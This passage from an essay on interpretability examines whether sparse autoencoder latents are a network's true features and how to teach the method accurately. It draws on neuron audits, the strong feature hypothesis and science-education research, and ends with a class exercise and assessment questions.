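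In a preliminary audit of the neurons in the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata treats a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with related side jobs. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata also followed neurons through training to see how side jobs arise. One detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might conclude that it combined unrelated things.

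In a footnote, Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how many weak activations one counts and on what one regards as a single job. A neuron for the Titanic, for example, also activates weakly for other voyages and steam engines. In small samples that included only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures. Both figures depend on judgements about what is related, and a critic could draw the line elsewhere.

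The technical companion by Tigges and colleagues followed in November. In a reply, *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) lists its findings that neurons are sparse and that most have a single combination of context and function. In the same reply, testingthewaters praises the work but notes that nobody knows whether the methods apply to laboratories' models with unpublished architectures.

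inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, tested the sparsity result on 23 open models. Tigges and colleagues had kept about 8% of the neurons in the parts of one model that were selected for each token, which raised the loss by 2.9%. inneratom-ai measured how many neurons other models need to stay within the same limit. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 per token to about 286,000.

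The number of active neurons is consistent with Cammarata's estimate, because each could still have only one function. The number also affects whether people could follow what a large model is doing. inneratom-ai plans a separate study of the 90% figure.

*Media Monitor* reports what other researchers told *MIT Technology Review* about the essay. Chris Potts of Stanford called it little more than a hunch, and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but not a significant change to the overall picture. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how a leading model works. Cammarata acknowledged that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

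Even if every neuron represented only one feature, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the network. Llama 3.1 8B has about 14,000 neurons in each layer, which write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions. If those neurons represent distinct properties that later layers can tell apart, the residual stream must hold more features than it has dimensions. Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition if feature directions don't line up with them or, as *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* adds, if the network represents features nonlinearly. Cammarata's argument therefore weakens the historical case for superposition more than it weakens the hypothesis itself.

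### The strong feature hypothesis

These disputes are partly about what a feature is supposed to explain. Smith (2024), in *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong*, separates two assumptions behind the search for a complete list of features. The first is that a network represents everything it works with as directions, and the second is that each direction has a single meaning people can understand in isolation. If both hold, a long enough list would fully describe the network. Smith, who was on Google DeepMind's interpretability team but wrote in a personal capacity, thinks the evidence supports only the weaker claim that networks represent many things as directions.

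Some of Smith's doubts concern the idea of a simple meaning. "Dog" and "greyhound" both seem simple, though one contains the other, and nothing in the world determines which one a network should treat as basic. A variable may also have no meaning in terms of the input. For example, a program that repeats a step five times needs a counter, but someone who looks only at the texts on which the counter is high may never work out what it is. In small Pythia models, Smith found latents that seemed to represent whether a noun was singular or plural within one grammatical task, but the general text that activated them most strongly suggested a narrower meaning.

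The philosopher Daniel Dennett raises a more fundamental objection. A chess player may know how a knight moves without having a mental sentence that states the rule. If all knowledge required an explicit representation, the player would also need to know how to use that representation, and that knowledge would need its own representation, and so on without end. At some point, a mechanism must do the right thing without a further representation. Smith calls such knowledge tacit and suggests that much of a network's knowledge may be tacit too.

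The addition mechanism in Llama may be an example. The model represents the sum 14 explicitly, but the knowledge of how to add seems to lie in how the 28 neurons work together. A list of directions could include the two inputs and the sum and still leave out how the model computes the sum from the inputs. This is a good argument against treating the list as a complete explanation, but a weaker one against the claim that the list exists, since someone can believe in real features and agree that explaining the network also requires describing its mechanisms.

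In a later review of the essay, Smith wrote that it should have been more confident and that "is wrong" would have been a better title. Smith now thinks the endless regress rules out any version of the view that requires understandable meanings. A version in which directions are the network's main internal format, whatever they mean, seems to Smith easier to defend but still doubtful.

### Useful descriptions or real parts

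If the strong hypothesis fails, one alternative is to treat features as useful descriptions at a chosen level of detail. On this pragmatic view, asking whether a model has one feature for dogs or many for breeds is like asking whether a map should show streets or only motorways. Smith's review similarly treats SAEs as approximations for exploring a network, not as a search for its ground-truth variables. Cammarata, who believes much more strongly in the network's own units, also thinks it matters little exactly what counts as one thing.

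A pragmatic description can still be wrong. For example, researchers moved the activation to test the idea that positions between two days stand for times of day, and the result was not what the idea predicted. Researchers can choose freely only among descriptions that pass such tests.

Realists reply that the choice is narrower than it looks because good sparse descriptions converge. In 2024, in the discussion below the essay, Smith argued that a wide enough or well-tuned SAE ought to find ground-truth features if they existed, but knew of no evidence that this happened even in toy models. There is now evidence from synthetic data, where TopK recovered nearly all of Korznikov and colleagues' equally common features. The theory of atomic features also explains why many latents could persist as dictionaries grow. Bhalla and colleagues' work allows another kind of realism, in which the manifolds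 are real and the latents are interchangeable ways of covering them.

Agreement between descriptions alone doesn't show that a network computes with what they share. Several research groups, using different methods, found the circle of weekdays in different models, yet Llama appears to add without rotating around it. Similar patterns in the training text could lead many networks to form the same shape whether or not they calculate with it.

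Researchers could test realism against pragmatism by using several descriptions of the same layer to predict the effects of interventions on tasks that weren't used to produce the descriptions. Realists, who think the network has one basic set of features, should expect the same description to do best on nearly every task, while pragmatists, who think features are descriptions chosen for a purpose, should expect the best one to change with the task. So far, the circle predicts what happens when researchers replace the starting day, ordinary numbers predict the sum, and a direction outside the circle's plane predicts the hour. But these results concern different properties at different places in the network, so a realist can count all three as real features.

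## What an accurate lesson would say

An instructor can describe sparse autoencoders accurately in about half a minute:

A sparse autoencoder gives us one useful description of a network's activations, as sums of a few directions. The description depends on the autoencoder's width, how many latents we let fire, the training data and the random seed. Each latent is a hypothesis about a feature of the network, and we test each one before we rely on it.

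This statement stays true whether or not networks turn out to have one basic set of features, so students won't have to unlearn it later. It is also consistent with the fact that some latents pass their tests.

### Common sentences and their replacements

The table lists six sentences that students often meet, with a more accurate version of each and a finding that requires the change.

| Common sentence | Accurate replacement | Finding |
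|---|---|---|
| "SAEs solve superposition." | "If a layer stores features in superposition, an SAE may recover some of them." | On synthetic data with unequal frequencies, three of Korznikov and colleagues' four designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. |
| "An SAE finds the model's features." | "An SAE learns one sparse description of the activations. Each latent is a candidate feature." | Two SAEs on Llama 3 8B that differed only in their seed shared 30% of their latents. |
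| "Latents are monosemantic." | "Many latents fire mostly on one kind of text, at least when they fire strongly." | The Arabic-script latent was right on 98% of tokens when strongly active and on 25% when barely active. |
| "Researchers found millions of features." | "Researchers trained a dictionary with millions of latents." | The designer chooses the width, and 65% of the latents in the widest Claude 3 Sonnet dictionary were dead. |
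| "Latent 107 is France." | "Latent 107 fires mostly on text about France. We don't yet know how much of that text it misses." | A latent for words that start with S did not fire on "short". |
| "Steering proves that this is the feature." | "Adding this direction changes the output in the way the label predicts." | SAEs whose directions stayed close to random ones did as well at editing as a fully trained SAE. |

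The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) introduces SAEs as a way "to resolve this tangled representation", which presents the method's aim as its result. Another textbook, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), covers the same mathematics conditionally. It begins its argument with "If superposition is real" and describes sparse activity as a hope. It also gives beginners the main lesson of the uniqueness theorems in one sentence, warning that if two true features always occur together, no reconstruction objective can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

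Using the word "feature" loosely also causes confusion. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls dead latents features, although a unit that never fires can't represent anything. The same review suggests that fully disentangling the largest models may take SAEs with tens to hundreds of millions of features. A student can't tell whether this number is an SAE width someone would choose or a fact about the network. Writing "latents" in both places removes the confusion.

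*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives a count of features in its title and states that the reconstruction loss ensures that features in the sparse code are present in the activations. The latent that a sparse autoencoder creates for a pair of independent features is a counterexample to that statement.

### One slide rewritten

Minneker's slide on SAEs has a heading, a statement of the problem, an example with two latents, the training objective and two results. A version with the same parts could read as follows.

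An accurate lesson would say that sparse autoencoders propose candidate features. A layer may represent more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions, a hypothesis called superposition. For example, one neuron might fire for "France", "cheese" and "revolution", while one autoencoder latent fires mostly on text about France and another mostly on text about dairy products. We would still need to test which texts about France the first latent misses and what changes if we remove it. The training loss adds the squared reconstruction error to an L1 penalty on the latents' total activity, and neither term rewards a match with the network's own features. In a one-layer research model, Bricken and colleagues found latents that were much more monosemantic than neurons. Templeton and colleagues trained up to 34 million latents on Claude 3 Sonnet and found that turning up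 some of them changed the model's behaviour as their labels predicted. However, their largest dictionary had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs that the model could name.

The original gives no model or dictionary for latents 107 and 238, so the new version presents them as an illustration. The most important addition is the line about what the objective doesn't reward. Without it, students tend to assume that a method for finding features must have been trained to find them. An instructor who needs space can cut latent 238 before cutting that line or the two open questions.

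Minneker's class vote would fit well right after this slide. One of its claims, that SAE features correspond to concepts people can interpret, is hard to vote on because it could mean some features or all of them. The instructor could split it into "Some latents fire mostly on one concept" and "Every latent matches one feature of the network". Solid evidence supports the first, and a good deal of evidence goes against the second.

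### Students who take models for copies

A dictionary of latents is a scientific model, a simplified description that people build for a purpose. Research in science education suggests that many students see such models as copies of the real thing. In *Understanding models and their use in science*, Grosslight, Unger and colleagues (1991) interviewed 33 seventh-graders and 22 eleventh-grade honours students and distinguished three levels of understanding. At the lowest level, students treat a model as a reduced copy of reality. At the middle level, they recognise that it has a purpose but still judge it largely by how closely it resembles the original. At the highest level, they see it as something built to test ideas.

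The share of students who see models as copies of reality depends on whom researchers ask and how. In *Students' concept of models*, Treagust, Chittleborough and Mamiala had about 250 Australian pupils choose between two statements. Overall, 21% chose the statement that models are "accurate duplicates of reality" over the one that they represent ideas or how things work. Only 9% of the Year 11 pupils, who had all chosen chemistry, did the same. In *Saudi Arabian secondary school students' understanding of scientific models and modeling*, Almasabi (2026) gave 400 girls in grades 10 to 12 a questionnaire with a five-point scale, where higher scores meant better understanding. They averaged 4.12 on models as tools for explanation but only 2.12 on the items about exact replicas. Scores did not differ significantly between grades.

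A student can hold both views at once. In *General model understanding in physics education*, Witteborn, Veith and Ubben (2026) surveyed 231 pupils at one German school and scored separately how much they valued a model's resemblance to the original and its function. The largest group, 45%, scored high on both, and only 22% valued function without tying it to resemblance. The equivalent mistake about SAEs would be to reason that a latent must be a true feature because it is useful for steering or for finding problems in an audit.

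University students are closer to the usual audience for lessons on SAEs. Aakre (2026), in *As close as it gets to the truth*, asked 757 Norwegian science students what makes a model scientific. One of the two main themes in their written answers was "the Truth", and they described models more often as products of science than as tools for doing it. In interviews reported in *Characterizing epistemic atomic modeling knowledge* (2025), undergraduate chemistry students also had relatively unsophisticated ideas of what counts as a model.

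None of these studies used a lesson on SAEs, and students of machine learning may do better, since many build models themselves. But the results give instructors a reason to check what their students believe instead of assuming that the words "model" and "hypothesis" will make the status of a latent clear.

### Does stating and refuting the misconception help?

A refutation text names a common misconception, states that it is wrong and explains the correct view. For SAEs, it could read:

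Nobody has established that the latents of a sparse autoencoder are the network's own features, though many people think they are. Training rewards accurate and sparse reconstruction, and one latent that combines two features can lower the loss more than separate latents can.

*The effectiveness of refutation text in confronting scientific misconceptions* (Danielson, Jacobson and colleagues, 2024) combined 76 studies with 10,265 participants. Each study compared a refutation text with another text on the same science topic. Readers of the refutation texts held more accurate beliefs, by an average of g = 0.37, where g is the difference between the groups' average scores divided by the spread of the scores. If scores follow a bell curve, the average reader of a refutation text does better than about 64% of those who read the other text. *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning* (Schroeder and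 Kucera, 2022) found a similar average of 0.41 in 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants.

These averages may overstate the benefit for a university course. Danielson and colleagues estimated that the true effect varies between studies with a standard deviation of about 0.33, so it could be near zero in many settings. Schroeder and Kucera mention an earlier review in which 11 studies of students in grade 11 or above showed no significant benefit.

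One university experiment also found no advantage in refuting misconceptions. Versteeg, van Loon and colleagues (2020), in *Refuting misconceptions in medical physiology*, gave 161 first-year medical students a test, then texts that explained the correct answers, then a second test. For half of the students, each text also named and refuted a misconception. Scores rose by 22.5 percentage points with the refutation and 22.8 without it, so the improvement seems to have come from the explanations. The experiment didn't compare either text with a lesson that states the misconception as fact.

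The timing of the correction may matter as much as its form. *Investigating the effects of explicit instructional approaches on students’ understanding* (2024) reports two experiments on teaching middle-school students about scientific models. Explaining the nature of models before an activity worked no better than letting students study by themselves. Students who got this guidance from the teacher during the activity did better than those who got it beforehand on every scale except the one about how models change. Pointing out a false match while students are looking at it might therefore work better than showing a slide of warnings at the start.

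All this evidence comes from other subjects. The articles that Danielson and colleagues combined appeared between 1986 and 2021, before the papers that courses on SAEs now assign. Instructors could test the rewritten slide by giving it to half of a class and the usual slide to the other half, then comparing the two groups' answers to questions like those at the end of the exercise below.

### A two-hour exercise

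The exercise starts with data whose features students know and ends with a language model whose features nobody knows.

| Minutes | Task |
|---|---|
| 0–10 | Read the opening statement and predict what share of latents two training runs will have in common |
| 10–55 | Train three SAEs on five known features |
| 55–90 | Compare SAEs with different seeds and widths on GPT-2 Small |
| 90–115 | Measure one latent's recall against labels |
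| 115–120 | Compare the results with the predictions |

The data contain five known features with perpendicular directions of length 1 in a 20-dimensional space, and each feature has strength 1 whenever it is present. Feature 1 occurs alone on 20% of inputs. Every other input contains exactly one of features 2 to 5, with equal probability, and half of these inputs also contain feature 1. The true L0, the average number of features present per input, is therefore 1.4. Students train a BatchTopK SAE without a constant offset in the decoder, first with the correct width and L0 and then with wrong ones.

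The table lists the solutions that a calculation favours. A latent counts as a match if its cosine similarity with at least one true feature reaches the threshold.

| Width | L0 | Squared error | Latents that match at 0.9 | Latents that match at 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | 0 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.15 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 5 of 9 | 9 of 9 |

In the second run, the SAE can use only one latent per input on average, so the latents for features 2 to 5 turn towards feature 1, as in *Sparse but Wrong*. This gives a squared error of 0.15, compared with 0.40 for the true dictionary. Each turned latent has a cosine of 0.85 with its original feature, so it passes a threshold of 0.7 but not 0.9.

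The third run has room for a latent for each of the nine kinds of input: five single features and four pairs. Every solution with no error at this L0 includes the four pair latents, although no pair is a true feature. All five true features are also in the dictionary, so students who only check whether each feature has a matching latent will see a perfect score. They also have to check whether each latent matches a feature. Even that check misses the problem if a cosine of 0.7 counts as a match, because a pair latent has a cosine of 0.71 with each of its two features.

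Students who finish early can try three latents, which can match at most three of the five features. They can also draw the strengths at random, so that a pair latent no longer fits every input that contains its two features.

The instructor should run the notebook in advance and save a good dictionary for each setting, because training may not reach these solutions. Plascencia (2026, *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*) trained 200 SAEs on synthetic features, some of which occurred only together with others. Reconstruction was nearly perfect, but no run recovered the full dictionary at a threshold of 0.95. The median similarity between a true feature and its best latent was only 0.5 to 0.7, and about ten times too many latents were active. BatchTopK prevents this excess by setting the number of active latents, but training can still get stuck. A failed run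 is useful in class if students can compare it with the saved dictionary and see that the two have similar errors but very different contents.

For the second part, the instructor trains three SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small before the class. SAEs A and B have 4,096 latents each and differ only in their random seed, while SAE C has 16,384. Training them during the class would be too rushed, because most of Ghosh and colleagues' BatchTopK latents for Gemma 2 2B after 5 million activation vectors did not match those from a full run.

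Students pair the latents of A and B one to one with the Hungarian algorithm, using the cosine similarity of their decoder directions. They count the pairs at or above 0.9 and repeat the count at 0.7. Here is a worked count for two invented dictionaries with four latents each:

| | B1 | B2 | B3 | B4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | **0.96** | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| A2 | 0.08 | **0.93** | 0.30 | 0.05 |
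| A3 | 0.11 | 0.91 | **0.35** | 0.09 |
| A4 | 0.15 | 0.06 | 0.13 | **0.74** |

The best one-to-one pairing is in bold. Two of its four pairs reach 0.9, so the dictionaries share 50% of their latents by this rule. At a threshold of 0.7, the share is 75%. It is also 75% at 0.9 if each latent in A is paired with its nearest latent in B, because A2 and A3 can then both be paired with B2. Students should therefore report the rule and the threshold along with the percentage. The title of a recent paper, *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), suggests that researchers haven't settled on a rule either.

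Comparing A with C shows the effect of width. At most 4,096 of C's latents can have a partner, so students report the share of A's latents that have one. Each student then picks five of C's latents that have no partner and reads the texts that activate them most strongly. Some of these latents may represent something that A missed, and others may combine things that A represents separately. Reading the texts often won't settle which, so students should write down a test that could.

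In the last part, students measure one latent's recall in detecting a word's first letter, which a program can label without error. They take 4,000 words that are single tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary, put each at the end of the same short prompt, and record which of A's latents fire on it. They use half of the words to choose the latent that best detects an initial S, and test it on the other half. Choosing and testing on the same words would favour a latent that happened to fit them.

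Suppose 200 of the 2,000 test words start with S, and the latent fires on 150 words, of which 141 start with S. Then

precision = 141/150 = 94%

recall = 141/200 = 70.5%

Students look up the 59 missed words and note which latent fires most strongly on each. If a missed word has its own latent, the cause may be absorption, but the S latent may also have a narrower meaning than its label. Removing the word's latent and checking whether the model can still spell the word would help distinguish these explanations, but this takes longer than the class allows.

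### Three assessment questions

True-or-false questions may miss what students have learned. In *Investigating epistemic emotions experienced while reading refutation texts*, people who read refutation texts did no better on true-or-false questions than people who read other texts, but they wrote better explanations. People can also know the right answer and fail to apply it. In *The Effect of Correcting Neuromyths on Students’ and Teachers’ Later Reasoning*, Lithander, Geraci and colleagues (2024) corrected false beliefs about learning and the brain, then asked participants to judge the reasoning of people in short scenarios. The corrections made both students' and teachers' beliefs more accurate, but improved only the students' judgements. The questions below therefore describe situations and ask for reasons.

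**Question 1.** A colleague trains an SAE that explains 90% of the variance in a layer, and concludes that it has found about 90% of the layer's features. What is wrong with this conclusion?

Explained variance measures how much of the activations the SAE reconstructs, not how many features it finds. Common and strong features contribute most of the variance, so an SAE can miss many rare ones with little drop in explained variance. It can also reconstruct activations well with latents that mix several features. Nobody knows how many features the layer has, so the percentage that an SAE finds can't be calculated.

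**Question 2.** A latent labelled "France" fires on 60 passages in a test set, and 57 of them are about France. The set contains 100 passages about France. A team wants to use the latent to find every text that mentions France. What would you advise?

*Model answer:* The latent's precision is 95%, but its recall is only 57%, so it would miss 43 of the 100 passages. The team can mostly trust it when it fires but should not conclude anything when it doesn't. They could look for other latents that fire on the missed passages. Since they already have labelled examples, they should also train a linear probe and compare it with the latent on new passages.

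**Question 3.** Two SAEs trained with different seeds share 80% of their latents at a threshold of 0.7. A student says the shared latents must be the network's true features. What is one reason to take the agreement seriously, and one reason it isn't proof?

When two training runs with different random starting weights produce matching latents, the agreement shows that these latents don't depend on the starting weights. In one study, hardly any latents recurred across seeds when the network was untrained, so agreement can reflect something the network has learned. But both runs used the same data and objective, so they could have made the same mistake. In the exercise with nine latents, every solution with no error includes four latents for pairs that aren't features. The matching threshold is also low enough for a compound to match one of its parts.

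An answer to the third question should not get full marks if it gives only the objection. The lesson should teach students to weigh evidence, and a student who dismisses every latent has misunderstood it as badly as one who accepts every latent as a true feature.

### Objections to the cautious wording

The accurate story is simple enough for beginners. Instructors can say that an SAE produces candidate features, which is no more complicated than the popular claim that it finds the model's features. A first lesson shouldn't cover every failure that researchers have found, and students can learn about the exceptions later.

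Teaching the wrong version first can also make the correct one harder to learn. Washington State University's *Facts alone fall short in correcting science misinformation* (2024) calls this "conceptual contamination". Witteborn and colleagues give an example from physics, where students who think the Bohr model's fixed orbits are physically real find it harder to move on to more abstract theories of the atom. A simplified account does less harm if students know it is simplified.

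Corrections can also be short. *Interventions to Dispel Neuromyths in Educational Settings* describes an experiment in which the words "This statement is false" reduced belief in myths about the brain as much as longer explanations did, even a month later. The review calls this result puzzling, and other researchers expected explanations to matter more. The result suggests that an instructor with little time should still include the one-line correction. Students who have to use SAEs also need the explanation, because knowing that a claim is false doesn't tell them what to test.

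A second worry is that too many caveats make students cynical about interpretability, or about research in general. Evidence from refutation texts is mildly reassuring. Danielson and colleagues found no significant effect on readers' attitudes (g = 0.08) or negative emotions (g = −0.04). But only seven studies measured each outcome, and they don't show how a long list of problems affects a student's interest in a young field.

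The worry is a good argument against teaching only failures, which would be inaccurate as well as discouraging. The exercise starts with settings in which all five features can be recovered, and it gives students a way to tell a good latent from a bad one. The lesson should also include favourable results, such as the removal test on the Arabic-script latent and the discovery of the weekday circle.

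The most serious objection is that the strong claim may still prove right. *Understanding AI from the Inside* argues that early work on dictionary learning gives fair confidence that the method can recover the structure of superposition, if the superposition hypothesis holds. Peng and colleagues' theory gives a more precise reason to expect some latents to persist as dictionaries grow. An instructor should mention this possibility, perhaps as an open research question.

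Calling latents hypotheses does little harm if they turn out to be the network's true features, because students would then just learn that many of the hypotheses had been confirmed. If the stronger claim is wrong, students who learned it as fact will be confident in an error, and such errors are hard to correct. In Versteeg and colleagues' experiment, students who read the refutations corrected 61% of the wrong answers they had been unsure about, but only 36% of those they had been confident about.

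Instructors can also decide in advance what would justify stronger wording. Korznikov and colleagues propose that a new SAE design should substantially outperform SAEs with frozen random parts, and regard this as stronger evidence that the design learns genuine features. If a design passed this test and its common latents also recurred across seeds and widths, instructors could write on a slide that it recovers many of the common features in the networks tested. They should name the design and the networks, because one design's success would not show that other designs recover these features too.
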